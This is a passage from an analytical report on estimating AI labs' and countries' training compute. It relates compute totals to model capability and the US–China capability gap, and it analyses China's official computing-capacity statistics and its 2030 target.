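OpenAI's number can be checked independently against its cloud spending. It reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which Epoch AI converted at market rental prices into 1.64 million H100e. For the end of 2024, though, the spending implies 506,000 H100e, while the power disclosure implies 384,000. Anthropic's capacity is harder to estimate. The main evidence is a leaked memo from OpenAI to its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42%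 of OpenAI's. Its chips may be cheaper, or most of its growth may have come late in the year, but a competitor's memo is not strong evidence.

Labs that belong to large technology companies are the hardest to estimate. Google said only that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, which also runs some of DeepMind's models for customers. Epoch AI therefore thinks DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million H100e. Most of the Chinese labs that ChinaTalk considers major (ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent) also belong to companies with many other uses for their chips. Smaller Chinese developers sometimes reveal a little about their compute. Epoch AI found a job advertisement in which Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, sought someone to procure cloud compute, but it gave no quantity. A rival without better sources might have to accept a range of 5%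 to 30% for the leading Chinese lab's share of national compute.

A lab's share can also change quickly while the national total stays the same. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e. The leading labs have also been growing faster than the industry. If two labs together held 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled it each year while the total tripled, they would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. An estimate of a leading lab's share from 2025 data is likely to be too low for 2027.

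### Serving users, experiments and the final run

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, which left about 900,000 H100e for research and training. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $6.8 billion in compute spending on research, or nearly three quarters. Anthropic's 2025 split was about 60% for research and 40% for serving users. Epoch AI calculated this from press reports that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training and had earned a 40% gross margin on revenue of $4.5 billion. That margin implies $2.7 billion in costs, presumably for running its models for customers.

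A rival can repeat this calculation for any company whose revenue and margins it knows. The calculation is less useful for a company like ByteDance, whose revenue comes mostly from advertising. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate implies that only 23% of China's deployed chips (128,000 of 558,000 H100e) are for training, but the rest include chips for video recommendations and surveillance as well as chatbots. The leading lab probably devotes a larger share of its compute to research than the country does.

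The share of compute that goes to a single run is the least visible, because companies rarely publish what they spend on experiments. Denain and Wu estimated it for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They divided the estimated FLOP of each company's released models by chip speed and utilisation to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. For OpenAI in 2024 the figure was 9.6%, about $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

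MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, though this is too low because the spending total still includes research on Hailuo.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the 25% in the table, because they cover all the models a company released over a year and the 25% covers only the chips assigned to one run while it lasts. A 90-day run on 25% of the research chips uses only 6% of a year's research compute. If OpenAI had put its 9.6% into a single 90-day run, the run would have needed 39% of its research chips. So 25% is plausible for a lab that spends like OpenAI and trains more than one model a year. The comparison is rough because Denain and Wu measured dollars. Chips idle more during experiments than during a final run, so the final run's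 share of FLOP is probably higher than its share of spending.

Applying the same 25% to OpenAI's 900,000 research chips gives a training run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's researchers estimate 4 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 3, the largest run they knew of in mid-2025, so the method at least gives the right order of magnitude.

Suppose a rival knows a country's total compute exactly, but can say only that the leading lab has 5% to 30% of it, that research gets 25% to 75% of the lab's share, and that one run gets 10% to 50% of the research chips. These ranges are guesses, but the evidence doesn't justify much narrower ones for China. If the errors are independent, the largest 90-day run lies between about 1.5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a 14-fold range. If the total is also uncertain, at 1.15 to 3 million chips, the range widens to about 17-fold. An honest and exact declaration of the total would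 therefore narrow the estimate from 17-fold to 14-fold. Information about one lab's accounts would probably help more.

A declared usage total would help more than a capacity total, because it already leaves out the chips that serve users. As a rough example, ChinaTalk estimates that China uses 298 million H100e-hours a year for training. At 35% utilisation, that is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP for the whole country, so no single run could be larger. This limit is far tighter than 5 × 10^27 FLOP, but it applies only to that year, and the country could train much more in the next one.

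A rival could also look for the largest cluster instead of estimating the three shares. The run in the table needs 22,500 H100e, or about 30,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, and labs usually keep the chips for a run close together. In late 2024 Meta said it was training its next models on 100,000 H100s, about 15% of its AI compute at the time. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, finds that Chinese frontier training still relies largely on Blackwell-class chips that companies access through partners abroad. Those chips are probably not in China's official total, so a rival that applied the three shares to that total could miss the country's largest run.

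### Equal totals, unequal ceilings

ChinaTalk's imaginary countries, Nvidiana and Huaweiopolis, have 2 million H100e each, so the formula gives both a ceiling of 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP. But if each trained only on its newest chips, the ceilings would be 2 × 10^27 FLOP for Nvidiana and 3.4 × 10^26 for Huaweiopolis, a sixfold difference. At 2.53 H100e per Blackwell, Nvidiana's 300,000 newest chips equal about 760,000 H100e, while Huaweiopolis's 50,000 equal about 127,000 and are spread over several clusters.

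Both countries could add their middle-ranking chips. In ChinaTalk's example, Nvidiana has 600,000 H100s and H800s, and Huaweiopolis has 450,000 chips, including weaker ones such as Huawei's 910B. Even if each of those 450,000 counted as a full H100, Huaweiopolis would have at most 577,000 H100e against Nvidiana's 1.36 million. The rest of Huaweiopolis's total is about 6.5 million older or weaker chips, many of them designed for running models.

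Chip quality's effect on training is easiest to see in the utilisation term. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so engineers divide it among many chips, which have to exchange results at every step and wait for the slowest. If the chips wait one second for every second they calculate, utilisation cannot exceed 50%. Data moves much more slowly between chips than inside them. The eight chips in an Nvidia B200 server can together read 64 terabytes a second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 terabytes a second with each other. Weaker chips each hold less of the model, so more data has to move between chips.

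ChinaTalk also argues that slow memory would leave much of Huaweiopolis's computing speed unusable, especially for inference. It compares single chips, with memory speeds of 8 terabytes a second for a Blackwell and 3.2 for Huawei's 910C. But if two countries have equal compute totals, the one with weaker chips has more of them, so the better comparison is memory speed relative to computing speed. By the specifications that Blablová and Rahman list, the 910C can read 4.3 gigabytes a second for each TFLOP/s, and the B200 only 3.6. The H20, part of Huaweiopolis's bottom tier, also has fast memory for its computing speed. Memory speed is therefore a weak reason to expect Huaweiopolis to fall behind at the same total.

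The links between chips are a better reason. The 910C nearly matches the B200 in link speed per TFLOP/s, but traffic grows when engineers divide a model among more chips. Software adds to the loss. Developers complain that CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, is unstable and poorly documented, and Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their code. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models in their data for 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

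ChinaTalk warns that in extreme cases training on slow links could fail altogether, because updates to the model would arrive late or out of step. This could happen if the chips carry on without waiting for each other. If they do wait, as they usually do in large runs, slow links instead make the run slower and more expensive. If slow links cut Huaweiopolis's utilisation from 35% to 15% across its whole stock, the ceiling would still be 2.3 × 10^27, slightly more than Nvidiana could reach with only its newest chips. To reach that ceiling, Huaweiopolis would need to link 7 million chips, which no one has come close to doing. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, shown in 2026, links 8,192 chips.

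A rival could easily tell the two countries apart if it knew their chip types and the size of their largest clusters, but it can't learn either from a total.

### Pooling a country's labs

The factor of 80 between the ceiling and the likely run is the product of ten, two and four. A government that merged all its labs, but kept serving users and running experiments as before, would remove only the factor of ten and could train a model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach the ceiling, it would also have to stop serving users, which accounts for the factor of two, and give up nearly all other research during the run, which accounts for the factor of four.

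In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that consolidating American compute would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much compute, compared with ten times for the imaginary Chinese lab that starts with 10% of its country's total. If investment also rose to a share of GDP similar to the Apollo programme's, the United States could have 27 million H100e in one project by the end of 2027. Running for 100 days at FP8 and 40% utilisation, these would perform about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, some 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for Grok 3.

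They did not think electricity would stop the project. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority. At 680 H100s per megawatt, China's 1.8 million H100e would need about 2.6 gigawatts. Weaker chips would use more power, but electricity is unlikely to be the main obstacle in China either.

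Location is a bigger problem, because a state would have to move its chips into a few places or train across many data centres at once. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that an American network of data centres could support runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030 if the connections between them were fast enough. China's stock would be harder to combine, because it mixes Nvidia and Huawei chips that need different software, and part of it sits in small centres that local governments built. The official count of large clusters may also be too high. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes Chinese media reports of "fake" and "pseudo" 10,000-chip clusters.

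The owners would also resist concentrating their chips. Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely that state media have called their rivalry the "Hundred Model War", and ChinaTalk doubts that they would do it voluntarily. Beijing could order them to, but it couldn't commandeer the chips they rent in Malaysia. Washington could probably cut off many of those just when China needed them, since American companies run some of the largest sites.

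Time may be the hardest constraint. Engineers normally test a new training method at several smaller scales before a large run, and each test has to finish before the next can begin. Berg and Ho suggest that this partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. A state that jumped straight from 6 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP would risk wasting three months of the whole country's compute on a failed run. It could get near the ceiling if it had mostly similar chips in a few well-connected sites, a method already tested at nearly the same scale, and a reason to shut down its chatbots and recommendation systems for about three months. China doesn't seem to meet the first condition now. The United States comes closer, but it would have to take the chips from companies that earn tens of billions of dollars with them.

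Partial pooling is much easier. Suppose a government gave one lab 30% of the 1.8 million H100e, and the lab used 80% of its share for research and half of that research compute for a single run. The run would reach about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times the figure in the table, without changing the country's declared total.

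## From training compute to model capability

Under the shares assumed above, China's 1.8 million H100e would give its leading lab a training run of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Since 2020, researchers have been able to use a model's training compute to estimate how well it will predict text, but it is much harder to predict what the model can do.

### Scaling laws

Developers first pre-train a language model by having it predict the next token of a text, across trillions of tokens. They measure the model's error, or loss, by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and averaging over many tokens. If the model typically gives the right token a 20% chance, the loss is about 1.6. At 40%, it is about 0.9.

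A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers add compute, data and parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) found that loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the training compute, so ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%.

Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind revised this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. By the account of Convergence, a research group that studies AI scenarios, they trained over 400 models to find the best ratio of compute to data. They fitted this formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

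loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with fixed compute must choose between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best choice is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and that labs had been building models too large for their data.

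For a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the best choice is about 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, and the formula gives a loss of 1.81. With ten times the compute, the loss falls to 1.78, and the model's typical probability for the right token rises from 16.3% to 16.9%. Both loss estimates extrapolate far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, but they show how little the loss changes at this scale.

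A rival can't tell from a loss of 1.78 whether a model can find a flaw in a web browser or plan an experiment. In an older study, Epoch AI used scaling laws to calculate each model's loss, fitted curves from loss to benchmark scores, and checked how well such curves would have predicted past results. These curves are based on existing models, so they are little help in predicting an ability that no model has shown yet.

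### What compute predicts about test scores

Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, compared compute directly with scores on two tests instead of with loss. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, a tenfold increase added about 17 points, with much more scatter. Newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute. Denain had to leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no compute estimates.

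A rival could use that slope to convert its uncertainty about the size of a training run into a range of test scores. Even if it knew the national total exactly, the largest run could still fall anywhere in a 14-fold range, which corresponds to about 14 points on GPQA Diamond. But the slope is no longer useful at the frontier, because by spring 2026 the best American model scored 96% on that test and the best Chinese model 90%, leaving little room for more compute to raise scores.

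The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) partly avoids this problem because it combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score and can add harder ones. Epoch AI lists training-compute estimates for some of the models it scores, up to December 2025.

| Model | Version released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 136.5 |
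| Grok 3 (xAI) | April 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 144.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

Grok 3 used about 100 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3 but scored only two points higher, a difference within the margin of error. Models released in 2025 that used between 3 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP score from 130 to 145. According to Epoch AI, the world's best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so models trained with similar compute can differ by about a year of progress.

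Compute still matters in these data. No listed model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP scores much above 145, and the two that do better, GPT-5 and Grok 4, used at least 15 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI labels the compute estimates for both speculative.

### Better methods and effective compute

Most of the scatter in the table comes from differences in when the models were trained. Developers keep finding better architectures, cleaner data and better training recipes, so the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year. Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little compute a method needs to reach that level. Effective compute is the FLOP used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained since a chosen starting date. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a lab can do with 6 × 10^25 FLOP what would have taken 1.8 × 10^26 a year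 earlier.

Published estimates of the annual gain range from about 3 times to about 6 times, and the higher estimate has a range of 1 to 50. The compute a follower needs to match an existing model falls by an estimated 16 to 60 times a year. A follower can use published methods, hire people who know what worked, and train on text written by stronger models, while the leader has to discover what works.

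| Assumed gain in one year | Effective compute of a 6 × 10^25 FLOP run |
|---|---|
| None | 6 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 50 times | 3 × 10^27 |
| 16 times (catching up) | 9.6 × 10^26 |
| 60 times (catching up) | 3.6 × 10^27 |

The catch-up figures are very high, but the Epoch AI data contain examples of about that size. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scored 130.0 with an estimated 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 130.7 the following March with 2.3 × 10^24. That is a 12-fold reduction in compute in under nine months, or roughly 30-fold a year. One pair of models is poor evidence for a general rate, and the compute estimate for Claude is speculative. Still, a rival asking whether China can match last year's best American model should probably assume a much higher rate of efficiency gains than one asking how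 far America's leading lab will get next year.

These gains add a little or a lot to the rival's error, depending on which estimate is right. Without a declaration, the size of the largest run was uncertain by a factor of about 17. If the error in the yearly gain is independent of that error, effective compute a year later is uncertain by a factor of about 18 when the gain is between 3 and 6 times, and about 125 when it could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times.

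These ranges are easier to understand as time. Epoch AI finds that the compute of frontier training runs has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. Methods also improve threefold a year, so effective compute at the frontier grows about 13-fold annually. At that rate, an 18-fold range covers a little over a year of progress, and a 125-fold range covers about 22 months. An exact declaration of the national total would shorten either range by less than a month.

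Chinese labs also disclose more about their training methods than American labs do. They publish the parameters ("weights") of most of their leading models and often describe how they trained them, so American analysts have a fair idea of how efficiently Chinese labs train. American labs now publish little about their methods, so a Chinese analyst who assumed that they train as efficiently as DeepSeek would be guessing.

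### Compute spent after pre-training

Scaling laws predict pre-training loss, but pre-training now takes up a small part of the compute at the leading labs. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates by SemiAnalysis, a chip analysis firm, for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Pre-training's share of their compute falls from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training, which is everything done to the model afterwards and includes much reinforcement learning, rises from about 5% to 55%. These are an outside firm's estimates and partly a projection, but even if they are off by half, pre-training would still be a small part of the labs' compute.

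Reinforcement learning has no scaling law as well established as those for pretraining, and a small amount of it can raise capability substantially. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp used about 12% more training compute than the updated V3 of six months earlier but scored eight points higher, a gain of more than half a year's progress at the frontier. Some of that gain came from better data and architecture rather than reinforcement learning, but a rival that knew only the FLOP totals would have expected almost no change. Epoch AI calls training compute an increasingly unreliable proxy for capability, partly because compute used at different stages contributes unequally.

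A model's performance also depends on how much it computes when someone uses it. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and the same model does better on many problems if it can write more. The frontier on Epoch AI's index rose 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Evaluators therefore have to limit how much a model can compute. One test of hacking skills, described below, allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Training FLOP doesn't include this computation, but a country's total compute capacity limits how many copies of a strong model it can run and how long each can reason.

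A developer can also train on the outputs of a stronger model, including somebody else's, which is called distillation. The developer sends that model many questions and trains on the answers, sometimes with the reasoning behind them. DeepSeek has openly used answers from its R1 model to improve a smaller model from Alibaba. The student model gains abilities from the teacher, but its compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

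In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in this way, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The accusation comes from one side of the rivalry, and it is unclear how much capability the Chinese models gained. If they gained a lot, their quality depends on access to American models as well as on Chinese compute. A forecast based on compute alone would then be too low while that access lasted, and possibly too high after it ended for a lab that had learned to depend on it.

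The most practical difficulty is that the public curve relating training compute to capability ends in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training compute of their leading models. Epoch AI had no estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, all of which scored above GPT-5. In May 2026 it described its data on closed frontier models as limited from early 2025 on. To estimate the capability of a model trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2026, a rival would have to extrapolate from models nearly two years old.

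The US and Chinese governments might do better than Epoch AI here, since each could ask its own labs for their figures. Each would then have an accurate curve for its own country. To apply that curve to the other country, a government would have to assume that the labs there train in much the same way.

### Two cases that compute would have got wrong

DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800 chip-hours to train V3. At 35% utilisation, that comes to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate is 3.4 × 10^24. The 6 × N × D rule gives an independent check, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek reports that V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

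An analyst in 2024 estimating what that much compute could produce would have compared it with GPT-4, which used about six times as much. If the analyst ignored better methods, they would have expected a clearly weaker model. If they assumed that better methods tripled effective compute each year over the two years between GPT-4 and the updated V3, the effective compute would come to 3.1 × 10^25, and they would have forecast a model slightly better than GPT-4. At a sixfold gain each year, it would come to 1.2 × 10^26, nearly six times GPT-4's.

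DeepSeek's V3 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 on the index, level with OpenAI's o1-mini, released six months earlier. The higher rate of progress fits that result better, though part of the gain may have come from distillation. Even if DeepSeek reported only two thirds of its chip-hours, as ChinaTalk suspects, V3 would still have used only about a quarter of GPT-4's compute, so underreporting can't explain why it scored higher than expected.

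In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 with only about a sixth more compute. The release upset stock markets around the world, so investors were evidently not expecting it. A rival that relied on compute totals would have underestimated China's AI capability when the estimate mattered most to policy.

OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released that February. It has published neither figure, but Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is less than a fifth of Grok 3's compute, and GPT-5 scored 11 points higher than Grok 3. GPT-4.5 relied on a very large pre-training run. For GPT-5, OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller model and put more of its effort into reinforcement learning, which improved capability more per FLOP at the time.

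If a Chinese intelligence service had learned how many FLOP each run used, it might have concluded that OpenAI was slipping. The company's total compute would have been a better guide to its capability. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025, and the experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning behind GPT-5 all used that capacity. Labs with more compute can try more ideas before they commit to one, and the size of the final run doesn't include the compute spent on those trials.

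### How far China trails

For several years, the country with the most compute has also had the best models. Every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI measures China's lag by taking the best Chinese model on each day and counting how long ago the best American model was at the same level, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the average gap was seven months. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and never fell below four months.

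CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a different set of tests and arrived at a similar number. It assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty, then estimated all the abilities and difficulties together with a statistical fit. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested by spring 2026, came out at the level of GPT-5, which was eight months old.

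DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with models only two months old. CAISI estimates a lag of eight months and attributes the difference to the choice of tests. On public mathematics problems, V4 nearly matched the best American model, with 97% against 100% on one set. On a private software test that developers could not have prepared for, it scored 44% against 78%. CAISI's estimate is more believable because it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, although it is part of the US government and so belongs to one of the competitors.

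Estimates of the gap made later in 2026 range from four to nine months, mostly because researchers measured different things. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. This is nearly a comparison of Chinese and American models, since most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. The average gap in score was eight points, which would be closer to seven months at a rate of 14 points a year. The two measures can differ because progress comes in jumps.

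Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September report by Mozilla that found a lag of 4.4 months. Mozilla used data from METR, a non-profit that measures the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla promotes open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

The gap is wider in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had Moonshot's newest model attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It also failed in all 41 attempts to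 turn a browser flaw into full control of the machine, which the American models managed in about half of their attempts.

Percentage gaps look much smaller. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites an October finding by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a public test, against 83.4 for the best US model. That is a gap of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. In April, Caixin Global (2026) had reported a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index. When the best models all score above 80 on the same questions, a 3% difference can correspond to months of progress on harder work, so such figures are a poor way to judge a lead.

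The most recent estimate is also the least favourable to China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote on 27 November that the gap may reach nine months, and blamed American export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Rankings on the index can change quickly. The earlier Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September.

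### Comparing two totals

The five big American technology companies hold about 14 million H100e, five times ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million for China. If effective compute at the frontier grows 13-fold a year, that ratio would put China about seven and a half months behind. The range of 1.9 to 5.6 million in ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate gives a lag of about four to nine months, close to the spread of measured gaps.

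Comparing two countries' total compute is more informative than expected because a rival doesn't have to guess the three shares it needs to estimate one country's largest run. If both countries divide their compute in about the same way, those shares cancel out.

The match may still be partly luck, because individual training runs differ far more than the totals do. The largest Chinese run in Epoch AI's data, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, took an estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 33 times less than Grok 4. By the same arithmetic, a 33-fold difference should put China 16 months behind, more than twice the average gap, so Chinese labs have done much better than their known runs imply. They may train more efficiently, borrow more from American models or use more compute than they admit, and we can't tell these explanations apart from FLOP alone.

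Qian gives a reason to expect the totals to keep mattering: researchers in Chinese labs have less compute for trying new ideas, and the shortage makes it harder to attract talent working in the United States. If so, a country with less compute also finds better methods more slowly, and its disadvantage grows beyond the difference in chips. The capability gap hasn't closed since 2023, which is hard to explain if scarcity helps more than it hurts. Still, scarcity may well have pushed DeepSeek's engineers to economise, and the company's efficiency is the usual counterexample.

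Comparing compute totals fails to show who has the better models when the difference in compute is small. Epoch AI notes that the five developers with the most compute are not necessarily the ones with the best models. Google owned more AI chips than any other company at the end of 2025, and Anthropic had less capacity than OpenAI, yet Anthropic's model leads the Artificial Analysis comparison that Ahmed cites. A fivefold difference between countries has been enough to predict which is ahead, but a rival could not have correctly ranked the American labs from their chip counts.

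A rival can test models already on the market directly, so it doesn't need to estimate their capability from compute. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek V4, ran it on rented Nvidia chips and measured what it could do, and Chinese analysts can buy access to most American models. Estimates from compute are useful mainly for models that a developer hasn't released, including any that a government keeps for itself.

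## From successive totals to development timelines

From one total of a country's computing capacity, a rival can estimate how large a training run the country could carry out now. With a second total a few months later, the rival can also estimate how fast the country is adding chips. That rate is a better guide to when stronger models might arrive, and a rival can sometimes measure it more accurately than either total.

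### Which errors cancel out

If Chinese officials always missed a fifth of the country's AI chips, they would report 1,600 EFLOPS when the true number was 2,000, and 3,200 a year later when it was 4,000. Both totals would be 20% too low, but they would still correctly show a doubling. An unstated numerical precision also has little effect on the growth estimate if it stays the same, because it inflates or shrinks both totals by about the same factor.

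An error of constant size instead leaves the number of chips added between two reports correct but makes the growth rate wrong. China's official total rose 63% in nine months, from 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 to 2,592. If both totals leave out the same 450,000 H100e of smuggled chips, the rise with those chips included is 49%.

If officials change what they count between reports, the ratio and the difference between successive totals are both wrong. The industry ministry gave 1,882 EFLOPS for March 2026 and 2,185 for June, a rise of 16%, while the institute linked to the data agency gave 2,400 for June. A rival that compared the ministry's March total with the institute's June total would see a rise of 28%. If it then compared the institute's June total with the ministry's September total of 2,592, it would see a rise of only 8% and might wrongly conclude that growth had slowed over the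 summer.

The totals can also change in scope. The Russian news agency Interfax, in *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*, reports the 2,592 EFLOPS figure alongside a total of more than 3,100 EFLOPS (3.1 million PFLOPS) from the head of the data agency. The larger figure covers all computing, including ordinary servers.

Using figures from only one agency doesn't entirely remove the problem. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) reports that the head of the data agency put AI capacity at 780,000 PFLOPS (780 EFLOPS) in August 2025, almost the same as the ministry's 788 EFLOPS for that June. By June 2026, capacity had grown 3.1-fold on the data agency's figures and 2.8-fold on the ministry's.

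### China's official series

The ministry's totals are the longest run of comparable figures. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) gives the latest total, for the end of September 2026, and a 146% rise from a year earlier, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025.

| End of | Total (EFLOPS) | Added in the quarter (EFLOPS) | Added in the quarter (H100e) | Growth in the quarter |
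|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | | | |
| September 2025 | 1,054 (implied) | 266 | 269,000 | 34% |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 536 | 542,000 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 | 295,000 | 18% |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 | 306,000 | 16% |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 | 412,000 | 19% |

Capacity grew 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026, but a third of the increase came in the last quarter of 2025. Since then, capacity has grown at an annual rate of about 1.9-fold.

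The jump at the end of 2025 is hard to explain by new chips alone. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, which would equal about 600,000 H100e if every one were a 910C, its best chip that year. Companies may have switched on chips they had bought earlier, such as Nvidia's H20s. Officials may also have become better at counting. Huanqiu reported that ten provinces and cities had connected their own platforms to a national computing platform by August 2025, and a national monitoring platform covered 72% of capacity by March 2026, according to CGTN (2026). If officials counted 70% of real capacity in June 2025 and 90% in December, for example, real capacity would have grown 1.6-fold while the official total doubled.

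The 2026 increase fits the supply estimates better. The total rose by about 1 million H100e between January and September. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026, or about 660,000 in nine months if production is even. If other Chinese makers kept their share of roughly a fifth, they would bring that to about 850,000. Imports, smuggled chips or leftover stock could make up the rest.

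### The target for 2030

The industry ministry wants 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). To get there from 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, capacity would have to grow about 1.4-fold a year, far below the recent rate. An American analyst could infer that Beijing expects its build-out to slow sharply.

To reach the target from September's total, China would have to add about 1,700 EFLOPS a year, more than the 1,540 it added in the past twelve months. The growth rate would fall only because a similar yearly addition is a smaller share of a larger total. If capacity instead kept growing 1.9-fold a year, China would reach the target of 9,800 EFLOPS in the autumn of 2028, two years early.

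Officials may have chosen a number they were sure to reach, but outside forecasters expect much the same. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* describes a forecast of 10,524 EFLOPS by 2030 from the market research firm IDC and the Chinese technology company Inspur. They had recently raised their expected growth rate from 46.2% to 50.3% a year. Their forecast for 2026 was 2,576.5 EFLOPS, which the official total had already passed by September. IDC and Inspur seem to count differently from the officials, because their forecast implies only about 1,370 EFLOPS for 2025.

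A limited supply of memory chips could also explain the target. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data quickly. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips it thinks Huawei will make this year, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and half use a slower kind of memory.

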